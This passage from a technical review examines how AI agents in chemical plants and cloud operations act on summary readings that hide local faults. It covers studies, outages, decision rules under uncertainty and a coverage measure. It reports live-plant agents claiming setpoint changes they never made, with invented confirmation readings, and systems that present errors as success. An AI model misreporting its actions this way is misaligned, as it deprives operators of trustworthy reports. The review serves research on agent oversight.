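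A simulation also cannot test an action against faults it does not contain. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, make this point about their own agents, which handled faults in a simulated mixing unit and a simulated stirred reactor. When a check rejected an action, the agent received the reasons and tried again. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from a stuck cooling valve in all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in only four, and retrying never helped it recover.

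Vyas and colleagues conclude that checking and retrying cannot make up for not knowing where the fault is, but their experiments do not test this. The monitoring system told the agents what the fault was in every run, so GPT-4o-mini failed even though it had that information. The conclusion is still plausible, since an agent that cannot tell a blocked channel from a bad thermometer may keep proposing actions for the wrong one.

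### Agents on real equipment

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, October 2026) reports live runs on a plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Language models had to raise either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it. A fixed safety layer let them change one setpoint per run, within limits.

The agents succeeded in 12 of 14 runs. A run counted as a success if the 30-minute moving average of the one controlled variable entered its target band. This fairly tests whether an agent can control a variable, but it would miss a short spike, or a failing component elsewhere that did not affect the variable.

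The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, which the agents could learn only from the refusals. In at least four runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no command for more than three hours while it reported five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it blamed the plant. A log of the commands exposes such invented facts.

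Joo and Kim also replayed nine tasks from the plant's records, each with a tempting wrong answer. Agents avoided the wrong answer about 6% of the time when they saw only controller addresses and raw integers, 60% when the values came with names, units and quality flags, and 80% with a written description of the plant. As in Alhazmi's study, the form of the evidence made a large difference, although the names also gave agents information that the addresses did not.

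The plant's operators had encountered a hidden fault too. One lesson they recorded is that a status flag can show normal operation while the drying unit is in an abnormal cycle. Such lessons helped the agents only when included in the prompt. For two past incidents, Joo and Kim removed the lesson from the prompt but left it in a journal that the agents could search. The agents used the search tool in only 4 of 24 trials, and their scores fell.

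In a smaller case, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*) had agents write the control software for a real sorting machine with a conveyor and a robot arm. Messages from one device kept failing their checksum, a test that shows only whether a message arrived intact. The agent suspected wrong communication settings. After someone asked it to look at the raw bytes, it found that its own program was reading five bytes of a six-byte message. The checksum failures alone could not have shown which explanation was right.

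Liu and colleagues also describe an agent that claimed its program would miss no sensor events because the program sent the conveyor a stop command before analysing an image. The claim depended on when the conveyor actually stopped, which the agent had not checked. The indicator light at Three Mile Island misled operators in the same way, by showing that the command to close a relief valve had been sent when the valve was still open.

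### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested the same agent on the same local fault with an aggregate in some runs and the local readings in others. No such test appears to have been published, though two come close. In one, *Agent Harness Awareness* (2026), agents chose between software routes, some of which were degraded. When they received the verified condition of the routes, they completed 69 of 72 jobs at the first attempt and chose to wait in the other three, where both routes were degraded. When they received an input of the same structure without that information, they completed 50 of 72. This comparison measures the effect of telling agents the routes' condition, but it doesn't test local readings against an average of them.

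*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) tested an assistant for power-grid control rooms with and without summaries that a program computed from the data. The paper scored whether the evidence supported the assistant's answers, so a correct answer about a total would pass even if one line was overloaded.

None of these studies reports an accident at a working plant in which an AI agent acted on a summary that hid a local fault.

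The 100-tube reactor would suit the missing experiment. In half of the runs every tube is at 351 °C, and in the other half one tube is at 450 °C and the rest are at 350 °C, so the mean is always 351 °C. The agent's task is to raise output safely. Every version of its instructions should state that no tube may exceed 400 °C, because otherwise a failure might result from the goal the agent was given rather than from the aggregated readings it saw.

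| What the agent receives | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| The mean | Whether the agent acts on a reading that fits both reactors |
| The mean, and the hottest tube minus the median | Whether one well-chosen number is enough |
| All 100 temperatures | Whether the agent finds the hot tube in a long list |
| The mean, and a tool that returns all the temperatures | Whether the agent asks before it acts |
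| The mean, and 100 unrelated readings | Whether a longer input alone changes its behaviour |

An agent given only the mean is certain to raise the feed equally often in both reactors, apart from chance. It could also refuse or ask for more information, so how often it will raise the feed at all is unknown. The version with the tool may be the most informative, because the agents in South Korea so rarely searched the journal.

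The experimenters should count both the dangerous runs in which the agent raises the feed and the harmless runs in which it refuses to. Otherwise an agent that always refuses would get a perfect score. They should also test a simple rule on the same inputs, as Alhazmi did, to separate the value of the evidence from the skill of the model.

The experiment would need more runs than most of these studies used. It would need about 58 dangerous runs with each kind of input to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dangerous actions from 50% to 25% at the 5% significance level. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times per model, and Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once.

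## Health checks and AI agents in computer operations

A large cloud service is more like the 100-tube reactor than most chemical plants are. It often runs on many identical servers, and one can fail while the rest work normally.

### What an operations agent can see

Bilal and colleagues describe a typical task for an AI agent that repairs such a service. Responses slow down after a routine software release. The agent looks up what changed, runs a few queries, and proposes a remedy, such as undoing the change or moving traffic elsewhere. Its queries draw mainly on four kinds of evidence.

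| Evidence | What it contains | Is it already an aggregate? |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | A number recorded at intervals, such as the share of requests that succeed | Nearly always, over time and often over servers too |
| Log | A line of text for each event | Not until a program counts, samples or shortens the lines |
| Trace | The path of one request or task through the components that handled it | No, but many systems keep only a sample of traces |
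| Health check | The result of a small test request, repeated every few seconds | Yes, it reduces a server to pass or fail |

A health check covers only the parts of the server that the test request uses. If the test fetches a fixed page, a server that cannot reach its database can pass every time.

### A fast server that fails every request

Suppose 100 servers share a service's traffic equally, and server 37 loses its connection to the database. It still passes its health check but fails every request it receives. Those requests are 1% of the total, so the overall success rate is 99%. A healthy server takes 100 milliseconds to answer, while server 37 returns its error message in 5 milliseconds.

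The agent's task is to make the service faster. It sees each server's response time and the overall success rate, which is above the 98% target. Server 37 looks 20 times faster than the others, so the agent sends it more traffic. If every server gets traffic in proportion to its speed, server 37's share rises to 20 / (20 + 99) = 16.8%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sent to server 37 | 1% | 16.8% |
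| Requests that succeed | 99% | 83.2% |
| Requests that succeed if users' software retries once | 99.99% | 97.2% |
| Mean response time | 99 ms | 84 ms |

The agent's reasoning was sound for a service in which every server rejects 1% of requests as badly formed and server 37 has newer hardware, and the readings fit that service equally well. Retries hide the fault even better, because until the agent moves the traffic, a second attempt nearly always reaches a healthy server. The metric the agent was told to improve also improves.

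Software without AI can make the same mistake. A simple load balancer (a program that spreads requests across servers) that keeps the same number of requests open on every server would also send 16.8% of the traffic to server 37. Adding the lowest success rate of any server to the state summary would expose the fault, just as the hottest tube's temperature does in the reactor.

### Gray failure

Server 37 is an example of what *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) calls gray failure. Designers of fault-tolerant systems usually assume that a broken component stops completely, which is easy to detect. Drawing on experience with Microsoft's Azure cloud, Huang and colleagues argued that subtler faults, such as random packet loss, unreliable disks and memory shortages, tend to cause the major breakdowns. The defining feature of gray failure is *differential observability*, which means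 that a problem affects an application but the system's failure detectors do not detect it. Cloud services keep spare components in case of failure, but the spares help only if the system detects the failure, as *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) points out.

Automatic recovery can then make the problem worse. While the detector reports a weakened server as healthy, traffic keeps arriving until the server crashes. A restart makes it look healthy again, so the traffic returns and it crashes again. Eventually the automation removes the server and spreads its load over the others. If 100 servers each run at 80% of capacity, losing 10 of them pushes the rest to 89%, and losing 20 pushes the rest to 100%. The added load makes any other server with the same weakness more likely to fail.

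The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 shows the last part of this cycle. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect made gateway servers unresponsive under heavy load, and the service automatically redistributed traffic when capacity became unavailable. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers failed.

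Huang and colleagues recommend closing the gap between what different components treat as failure. In the example, the programs that send requests to server 37 receive errors that the health checker does not. Huang later presented Panorama, a system that uses this kind of evidence by having ordinary components observe one another.

### Two outages in October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database, became unreachable in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a stale check. One program writes plans that list the service's network addresses, and three independent copies of another program apply them. Each copy checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the current one. One copy was running very slowly, and after a second copy applied a much newer plan, the slow copy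 overwrote it with its old one. The second copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the service in that region. The automation could not repair the damage, and engineers took more than two and a half hours to restore the addresses.

Misleading health checks caused a further problem the next morning. AWS's load balancers run on many nodes, and a separate system removes any node that fails its checks. This system was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed on healthy nodes. The results alternated between pass and fail, so the nodes went in and out of service. The switching overloaded the checking system, and its delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover,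 which brought the healthy nodes back and ended the connection errors.

A health check can fail because the node is broken or because the checking system is faulty. When many nodes fail their checks at once and pass again moments later, the checking system is more likely to be at fault. Automation that judges each node separately can't detect this pattern, so an aggregate measure, the share of all nodes failing, would have been more informative here than any single node's result. AWS addresses the problem by limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed checks.

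On 29 October, health checks failed to detect a faulty set of customer settings at Azure Front Door, the Microsoft network through which users reach many websites and Microsoft services. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that new settings spread to the network's sites in stages, and that each stage must stay within strict limits on errors and delays before the next begins. The faulty settings passed every stage. The servers crashed only later, during a clean-up task that ran after they had loaded the settings. By then the settings had reached the whole network, and the system had saved them as the "last known good" version, which it uses for automatic rollback. Reloading the crashed servers' settings took about 4.5 hours.

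Every health reading in the rollout was accurate when the system took it, but the fault took longer to become detectable than the checks allowed for. Microsoft has since made servers finish processing new settings before they report success, so this kind of fault shows up within 10 seconds. It also lengthened the rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45, at least until further safeguards were ready.

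Neither company mentions an AI agent in its account. The outages are evidence about automation with fixed rules, and nobody has tested whether an agent would have done better. An agent told only that all the health checks had passed would have had no more basis for stopping the Front Door rollout than the automation had. Bilal and colleagues recommend staged rollouts with automatic rollback as a safeguard for agents that change live systems. Front Door had both safeguards, but they relied on the same health data.

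### Detecting a failed task and finding its origin

Operators also have to diagnose failures inside the agents. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests how much of an agent's trace a language model needs to do this. In each of its 312 simulated runs, a chain of components has to update one record. In 216 of the runs, one of nine components passes on a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, another component follows the reference and successfully updates the wrong record, and a final check finds the mismatch. The faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the wrong reference entered.

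Five models had to determine whether a run had failed and which step introduced the fault. With the full trace, they detected failures almost perfectly. They did just as well with only the general fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording such data, because the outcome of the final check was enough to detect a failure. They were less successful at identifying the step that introduced the fault.

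| Evidence the models received | How often they found the faulty step |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 34–97% |
| General OpenTelemetry fields only | 0–0.5% |
| Full trace without the references that components chose | 0% |
| Full trace without the records that link references to objects | 9–66% |
| Only the components' identities, their choices, the linking records and the final check | 86–100% |

The last three rows come from a 216-run subset, on which the full trace gave 40% to 100%. To find the origin, the models needed the faulty choice, who made it, and which record it pointed to. Details of tool calls and later changes added little, and four of the five models did as well or better without them.

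Missing evidence only partly explains the scores of zero. Without the chosen references, the two runs in a pair look identical, so a model that guessed between the two true origins would be right half the time. But 98% of the models' answers named the step where the wrong reference was first used. An agent that behaves this way in a live system would repair the component where the problem appeared and leave the faulty one in place.

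Zhu and Pu also gave the models pairs of runs with identical evidence but different origins, where the only correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient. When the evidence was sparse, no model named an origin. When it was longer but still insufficient, most models often named one, despite instructions to abstain. A second set of instructions required them to rule out other origins before answering.

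| Model | Unsupported answers, basic instructions | Unsupported answers, told to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The stricter instructions also made GPT-5.6 Sol abstain in 34% of the cases it could have answered, up from 24%. A long state summary may therefore be riskier than a short one that omits the same fact, because an agent has less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

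These runs are artificial, and nearly all use one kind of fault. On 218 traces of real failures from three public agent systems, the models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of cases with the full trace, and in none once the trace's content was removed. The effect is in the same direction as in the artificial runs, but real failures are clearly hard to diagnose even with complete records.

### Reports of success that are false

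In Zhu and Pu's runs, a reliable final check always revealed the failure. Some agent systems instead turn an internal error into fluent output that looks like success. In one incident, a system that wrote daily digests received error pages in place of its sources and produced an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis". Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, built an observer to catch such reports. An earlier study of the same system found that a person reading the output discovered about 70% of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing.

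The observer applies five fixed rules, such as looking for error codes inside finished text. If a rule fires, a language model judges the report and must quote the evidence word for word. The rules caught all six known false reports and raised no alarm on four sound ones, but they missed all four false reports of a new kind. Wu had written the rules from past incidents, so catching those six shows only that the rules would catch the old failures again. Four cases are also too few to measure precisely how often the rules miss new failures, since a detector that catches half of them would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

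A larger limit is that 16 of the system's 24 recorded incidents left nothing in the output for the observer to read. For instance, a program that dies silently produces no report. The observer then ran live for 12 days and flagged nothing. Wu had committed in advance to treat such a result as no evidence either way, rightly, since the system may have been healthy or the observer may have missed its failures.

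The observer also had ten silent failures. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete report and flagged it as cut short. Later audits of the surrounding system found worse cases, in which a check gave its most reassuring result because the check itself had failed. A program that verified an audit log returned "ok" after someone had deleted the whole log. A weekly health line stayed green for three months while it tested the backup language model instead of the main one. The study covers a single system, and its operator labelled the data with help from an AI model, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But anyone can use the auditors' method of asking what result a check would give if the thing it verifies had failed.

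### How plants and software differ

Many software actions are easier to undo than actions taken on a reactor. An agent that sent too much traffic to server 37 could restore the old shares as soon as it saw the success rate fall, and it could have tried the change on a small part of the traffic first. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly lists ways to make other actions reversible, including logs of every operation, older versions of data and read-only backups. Someone has to set these up beforehand, and they cannot undo an email that its recipient has read. As the Front Door outage showed, a rollback also depends on the accuracy of the health data used to decide which version to keep.

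Software can also leave less time to react. The operators at Tosco had about seven minutes between the first high temperature and the explosion. DynamoDB's addresses disappeared as soon as the clean-up routine deleted the plan, so the process safety time was close to zero. Other software faults last for months because nothing visibly breaks. In Wu's system, two programs saved empty notes for about five months and reported each one as recorded.

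More data is usually much easier to get in software. Measuring an unmeasured pipe may mean stripping insulation during a shutdown, whereas the success rate of each server is often already in a database. So if an agent sees only the overall rate, the cause is probably the design of its state summary, which is easy to change. Software loses this advantage when nobody recorded the evidence. An inspector can still measure a corroded pipe later, but if a program does not save the reference an agent chose, no later query can recover it.

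## Deciding whether to act when the evidence fits several states

An agent often has to choose while several states of the system still fit what it has seen, because the evidence it needs may not exist or may arrive too late. One cautious rule is to allow an action only if it is safe in every state in the compatible set C(y). If Safe(x) is the set of actions that would do no harm in state x, the allowed actions are those in Safe(x) for every x in C(y).

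For the reactor, the rule excludes raising the feed because a mean of 351 °C is compatible with tube 37 being at 450 °C. If the rule permits no useful action, the agent can probe for more evidence, leave things as they are, or hand the decision to a person. Lin and Wonham's theorem on safe controllers implies that some lost output is unavoidable.

The agent has to check each action against all the possible states together. Suppose a service has one of three possible faults, and each of three possible repairs is harmful under a different fault. Any two of the faults then share a safe repair, but no repair is safe under all three. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that supervises AI agents that repair cloud services. The paper uses an abstract version of this example to explain why the system tests each repair against every remaining fault at once.

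### A silent database server

The main case is a database that runs on three servers: a primary that accepts new data and two replicas that copy it. The primary stops answering queries. It may have crashed, or a network fault may have cut it off while it still accepts data from some users.

| Action | If the primary has crashed | If the primary is healthy but cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a replica to primary | Restores service | Creates two primaries with conflicting data |
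| Check the primary by another route | Harmless | Harmless |
| Wait, or call an engineer | Keeps the data safe, but the service stays down | Keeps the data safe |

Promoting a replica is safe only if the primary has crashed, so the agent has to check that first. It can check the server through a separate management connection and read the lease store, which records whether the primary is still renewing its claim to be in charge. If both checks also show the primary down, the agent may promote a replica.

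Asking more agents would not help, because five agents that cite the same failed query still have only one piece of evidence. He and Yu therefore count independent physical sources. To tolerate f faulty sources, their checker keeps a state in the compatible set until at least f + 1 sources contradict it. In the worked example f is 2, so all three routes must contradict the possibility that the primary is only cut off. Without a limit of this kind, the compatible-set rule would permit almost nothing, since one can always imagine a state in which every instrument is wrong.

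### Weighing the odds on the reactor

The cautious rule gives a state with one chance in a billion the same weight as one with one chance in ten. An agent with credible probabilities can weigh expected gains against expected losses instead. Suppose that raising the feed gains 1 unit if every tube is healthy and loses 10,000 if one is hot, while holding gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of a hot tube, raising the feed is worthwhile when

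(1 − p) × 1 > p × 10,000,

which means that p must be below about 1 in 10,000.

Suppose that one reactor in 1,000 has a tube running 100 °C too hot, and that the agent reads a mean of 350 °C. As before, the mean has a standard deviation of 3.01 °C, centred on 350 °C in a healthy reactor and on 351 °C in one with a hot tube. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much better the reading fits a reactor with a hot tube than a healthy one:

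exp(−(350 − 351)² / (2 × 3.01²)) ≈ 0.95.

The reading therefore lowers the chance of a hot tube from 0.100% to about 0.095%, which is still almost ten times the threshold. An agent that raised the feed anyway would lose about 8.5 units on average.

No ordinary reading of the mean would change this decision. The mean would have to fall to about 330 °C before the calculated risk dropped below the threshold, and a reading that low would be a sign of some other fault. The decision depends almost entirely on the losses and on how common hot tubes are. If only one reactor in 20,000 had a hot tube, raising the feed based on the mean alone would be the right choice.

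A scan of all 100 tubes does change the decision. Suppose the scan finds 99% of hot tubes and misses the rest because of faulty thermometers. If it finds none, the chance that a tube is hot is about 1 in 106,000, well below the threshold, so the agent can raise the feed.

### What a probe is worth

The value of a probe is the expected result of deciding with its answer, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. Without the scan, the agent's best choice is to hold, which is worth 0. With a perfect scan, it could raise the feed in the 99.9% of cases where no tube is hot, so the scan would be worth almost 1 unit. The table gives the value of less reliable scans, assuming they raise no false alarms.

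| Hot tubes the scan finds | Chance of a hot tube after a clean scan | Best decision after a clean scan | Value of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Raise the feed | 1.00 |
| 99% | 1 in 106,000 | Raise the feed | 0.90 |
| 95% | 1 in 21,000 | Raise the feed | 0.53 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,600 | Raise the feed | 0.05 |
| 80% | 1 in 5,300 | Hold | 0 |

A scan that finds only 80% of hot tubes still provides information, but the agent would hold whatever the scan showed, so the scan has no value here. The same is true of a second reading of the mean.

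The agent should probe when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks and the result will arrive in time to use. Calculating the benefit requires probabilities that the agent may not have. He and Yu's system can choose a probe without them, by picking the safe one with the most distinct predicted results across the remaining states.

### Was the agent's reasoning correct?

These calculations help to settle whether the agent in the opening example, which saw a mean of 351 °C and raised the feed, reasoned correctly. One objection is that a sound reasoner knows the maximum can be far above the mean. Even if no tube could be below 340 °C, a mean of 351 °C would allow one tube to be at 1,440 °C. If the agent inferred from the mean that every tube was safe, it made an elementary mistake, and the accident resulted from an ordinary reasoning error.

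The agent may not have made that inference, however. Its argument could have been:

- The mean is 351 °C.
- I may raise the feed whenever the mean is below 355 °C.
- Therefore I may raise the feed.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the rule in the middle is reliable only if the mean would reveal every condition that makes extra feed dangerous. That premise about coverage is unstated and false.

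*Reconstructive Authority Model* (Fernandez, 2026) similarly distinguishes the integrity of evidence from its coverage. Cryptographic checks can establish that nobody has altered a reading or the program that processed it, but not that the reading includes everything relevant to the action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has approval to transfer $10,000 when suspicious behaviour appears in a parallel session. The verified data do not cover that session, so every check passes and the transfer goes ahead.

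Fernandez proposes that before each action, the system should list what it has verified, what it assumes about the rest, and what it cannot observe. It should then allow the action, allow a narrower one, or stop. For the reactor, the system would list "no tube is far hotter than the mean" as an assumption, which an engineer could challenge. The agent might still be allowed to lower the feed but not to raise it.

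The paper's simulation is weak evidence for the method. When little of the state was visible, 42% of the actions taken under integrity checks were invalid, compared with none under Fernandez's method. But the method tested for the same conditions that defined a valid action in the simulation, so the design guaranteed that it would take no invalid actions.

Whether the reactor agent reasoned correctly depends on what it knew. If its instructions gave only the 355 °C limit, it applied them correctly, and the fault lies with whoever wrote them. If it also knew that no tube may exceed 400 °C and that a burst would be catastrophic, it should have noticed that it had no reading of any single tube. It could still correctly believe that the tubes were probably fine, since the chance was about 99.9%, but it should not have acted on that belief when the stakes required 99.99%. "Correct reasoning" therefore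 fairly describes the agent's inference about the reactor, but not always its decision.

The objection also has a practical limit. A perfect reasoner that saw only the mean would avoid the accident, but to do so it would also have to refuse to raise the feed in the 999 out of 1,000 reactors that have no hot tube.

### Strict checks that blocked every repair

In He and Yu's system, language models propose repairs with supporting arguments, and a program with fixed rules decides whether to allow each repair. The program checks that enough independent sources support the diagnosis and that the repair is safe under every fault that is still possible. It also checks that the permission and evidence are still valid when the repair takes effect.

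Such checks can block needed repairs as well as unsafe actions. In an early pilot, five language models worked on 40 incidents, 19 of which needed a repair. The checker allowed no unsafe actions, while a version in which the models debated and voted allowed three. But the checker also blocked all 19 needed repairs.

The prototype's design also contributed to this result. The checker rejected 140 of the models' 284 arguments, including 95 valid ones. It rejected those 95 because they came with cautious votes to probe or wait, and the prototype accepted an argument only if it came with a vote to act. The models also requested 549 probes, but the system ran none of them.

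He and Yu corrected these faults, replayed the pilot's recorded answers, and then tested live models on new incidents.

| Test | Unsafe actions admitted | Needed repairs made |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0 of 40 | 0 of 19 |
| Replay that keeps valid arguments | 0 of 40 | 5 of 19 |
| Replay that also runs probes | 0 of 40 | 19 of 19 |
| Live models on new incidents, without probes | 0 of 31 | 4 of 9 |
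| Live models on new incidents, with probes | 0 of 31 | 9 of 9 |

The replay with probes overstates the models' performance, because a program filled in logical steps that the models had left out. No program did this in the live tests, so they are better evidence that probes, rather than looser safety checks, restored the repairs. He and Yu wrote and labelled all the incidents, so the results may not hold for incidents that someone else chose.

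Adding models made little difference once one model could see all the evidence. Over five repeats of the live test, a single model made 43 of 45 needed repairs and groups of five made all 45. Neither arrangement led to an unsafe action in these incidents.

On a real database cluster, the system correctly declined to promote a replica when the primary was cut off rather than crashed. The cluster's standard failover software also prevented two primaries in every trial, so the system was not needed for that. The standard software replaced a crashed primary in about 10 seconds, versus about a minute with a language model supervising. He and Yu acknowledge that a conventional program reading the same three signals would have made the same promotion after a crash. They see more use for language models where the evidence includes free text, such as support tickets, or where a diagnosis takes many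 steps.

### Faults that nobody listed

He and Yu also included five incidents that each broke one of the system's assumptions. In one, the true fault was missing from the list of possible states. In another, a rule for interpreting the evidence was wrong. When simple programs replaced the language models, the checker allowed the unsafe action in all five incidents. With live models, 47 of 75 runs on the same incidents led to unsafe actions. In the other 28, the models refrained from acting.

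That hesitation does not reliably prevent harm. In a further set of incidents, a live model made 60 of 80 needed repairs and missed the other 20 because it left steps out of its arguments. A program that supplied the missing steps recovered all 20. But in an incident with a wrong rule, the program raised the number of unsafe actions from 0 in 20 runs to 20 in 20. The model had avoided harm there only because it failed to apply the rule. He and Yu leave the program switched off by default.

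If the evidence contradicts every state on the list, the compatible set is empty and the model is missing something. Read literally, the compatible-set rule would then permit any action, because no state remains in which the action could be unsafe. An implementation should instead stop and call for help.

### Counting "verify" and "hold" as answers

Tests of AI agents can encourage rash actions if they count only a repair as success. In Alhazmi's plant study, for instance, the agents intervened in most of the episodes that needed no intervention. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to score language models' advice in industrial plants. The advice has to pass five gates, and "verify", "hold" and "escalate" also count as valid answers when the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority.

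| Gate | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| T0 | The record of the proposed action is complete and well formed |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant |
| T2 | The agent understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or escalates |
| T3 | The agent has the authority, and the action follows procedure |
| T4 | The physical consequences are acceptable, including those of delay |

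Advice that fails any gate gets no overall score, so neither a good explanation nor a correct diagnosis can make up for a dangerous or impermissible action. The evaluator scores diagnosis separately, and an agent can pass with an incomplete diagnosis if it contains the problem safely.

The first release covers a stirred reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues had published no results for any model as of August 2026. The gates also depend on what engineers write into each plant's profile. A mean of 351 °C could pass T1 on the 100-tube reactor, since the reading is available, current and true. The gates would catch a hot tube hidden by that mean only if the profile required individual tube temperatures before a feed increase, or included a hot tube among the conditions T4 simulates.

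### When holding still is dangerous

T4 checks for unsafe delay because holding can also cause harm. The plant's profile or the evaluator's settings determine how far ahead the check extends, so an agent cannot pass by choosing a period that ends before the damage appears.

Holding can also lead to a loss, which was set to zero in the earlier calculation for the reactor. If a blocked channel is heating tube 37, as in the earlier example, the tube will burst ten minutes after it reaches 450 °C, even if the agent leaves the feed alone. With a 0.095% chance of such a tube, holding has an expected loss of about 9.5 units. Cutting the feed would be better if it saved the tube and caused a smaller loss than that.

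An agent that saw only the mean would face the same choice every day and might have to run the reactor at reduced feed permanently. A scan that finished within ten minutes would usually let it avoid that.

Under the compatible-set rule, holding has to pass the same test as any other action. When no option passes, the agent has to choose the least harmful one. It can compare expected losses if it has usable probabilities, and otherwise choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Engineers can also make the choice in advance, as Tosco did when it instructed operators to depressurise above 800 °F.

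A weakness of Fernandez's proposal is that a system that can never observe something it needs will halt indefinitely. Fernandez considers this useful because it shows engineers which instruments are missing. Halting may be reasonable for a bank transfer, which can usually be delayed, but a self-heating reaction will keep getting hotter while engineers add the missing instruments.

### Official guidance

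In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control. They wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because AI may be unreliable and may invent information. That reason does not directly address the hidden fault, in which the agent invents nothing.

Some of its other advice would help. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advise operators to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses. They say plants should set thresholds for returning to conventional automation, and that safety procedures should cover the new ways an AI system can fail.

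The agencies also advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. On the reactor, the 8.4 °C alarm described earlier would go off falsely about 1.3 times in every 1,000 rounds of readings. If a tube is actually hot in one round in 1,000, more than half of the alarms will be false.

One of the agencies' recommendations could make hidden faults harder to find. To keep attackers out, they prefer systems that send "required features or summaries" out of the plant's network without giving outside software lasting access to it. An AI agent outside the network might then receive the mean tube temperature and be unable to request the individual readings. Engineers can keep the security benefit by having the plant also send the hottest tube's temperature, but they have to anticipate that the agent will need it.

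Handing the decision to a person also has limits. An operator who sees the same mean as the agent has the same compatible set, so the handover helps only if they can get other evidence or know something the agent does not. CISA and its partners warn that relying on AI can erode the skills needed to run a plant by hand. Those skills may already be scarce. In a SANS Institute survey cited in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours.

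## Measuring and designing observation coverage

Before an agent can weigh its options, its designers need to know which dangers its evidence would miss. They can work this out one action at a time by listing every fault that would make the action harmful and every place where the fault could occur, then checking whether the evidence would reveal each one before the action could do harm. *Observation coverage* is the share of these fault and location pairs that the evidence would reveal in time. This working definition combines older ideas from safety engineering.

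### A coverage table for raising the feed

Suppose each of the reactor's 100 tubes has one thermometer halfway along it, which the agent reads once a minute. The agent also sees the pump's speed, the coolant flow and how far the coolant valve is open. As before, a blocked channel heats its tube by 5 °C a minute, so the tube goes from 350 °C to its 400 °C limit in ten minutes. In the table, we assume that the pump and the cooling surfaces deteriorate much more slowly.

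| Dangerous fault | Locations | Evidence that would reveal it | Delay | Oldest usable reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked coolant channel | 100 tubes | The tube's temperature minus the median | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Worn pump | 1 pump | Coolant flow minus the flow predicted from the pump's speed | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Dirty cooling surfaces | Whole reactor | Valve opening minus the opening expected at this feed rate | 1 hour | 1 day |
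| Hot spot near the end of a tube | 100 tubes | None | – | – |

There are 202 pairs, and the evidence reveals 102 of them in time, so the coverage for raising the feed is about 50%.

The last column determines how recent the evidence has to be. A blockage that began just under two minutes before a reading would not show in that reading, and the tube would reach 400 °C eight minutes after it. If the agent received all 100 temperatures only once an hour, then for the last 52 minutes of each hour it could not rule out that a tube was over the limit. In computer operations, too, evidence can go out of date. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of AI agents that investigate cloud services, warns that the services can change during an investigation and leave the agent reasoning from stale evidence.

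Each action needs its own table. Suppose cutting the feed could do harm only by overheating a furnace upstream, as the operators at Texas City feared. The table for cutting the feed then has one row and one location, so a single furnace thermometer gives 100% coverage. The same agent could then have enough evidence to cut the feed but not to raise it. To connect the reactor's one spare cooling line, the agent needs evidence that also shows which tube is hot.

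### Diagnostic coverage and its limits

Counting pairs treats a fault that happens every month like one that happens once a century. *Diagnostic coverage*, the nearest established measure, weights faults by how often they occur. Engineers use it for safety controls such as the circuit that stops a saw when someone opens its door. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's public accident insurers, gives the formula as

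DC = Σλ_DD / Σλ_D,

where Σλ_D is the total rate of dangerous failures and Σλ_DD is the rate of those that the tests detect. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, lists the standard bands. Coverage below 60% counts as none, 60% to 90% as low, 90% to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

Diagnostic coverage also concerns different faults from observation coverage, which describes how well an agent can see faults in the plant. The definition of diagnostic coverage in the standard IEC 61508, which Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* entry reproduces, covers hardware failures that automatic tests find, so the measure describes how well safety equipment checks itself.

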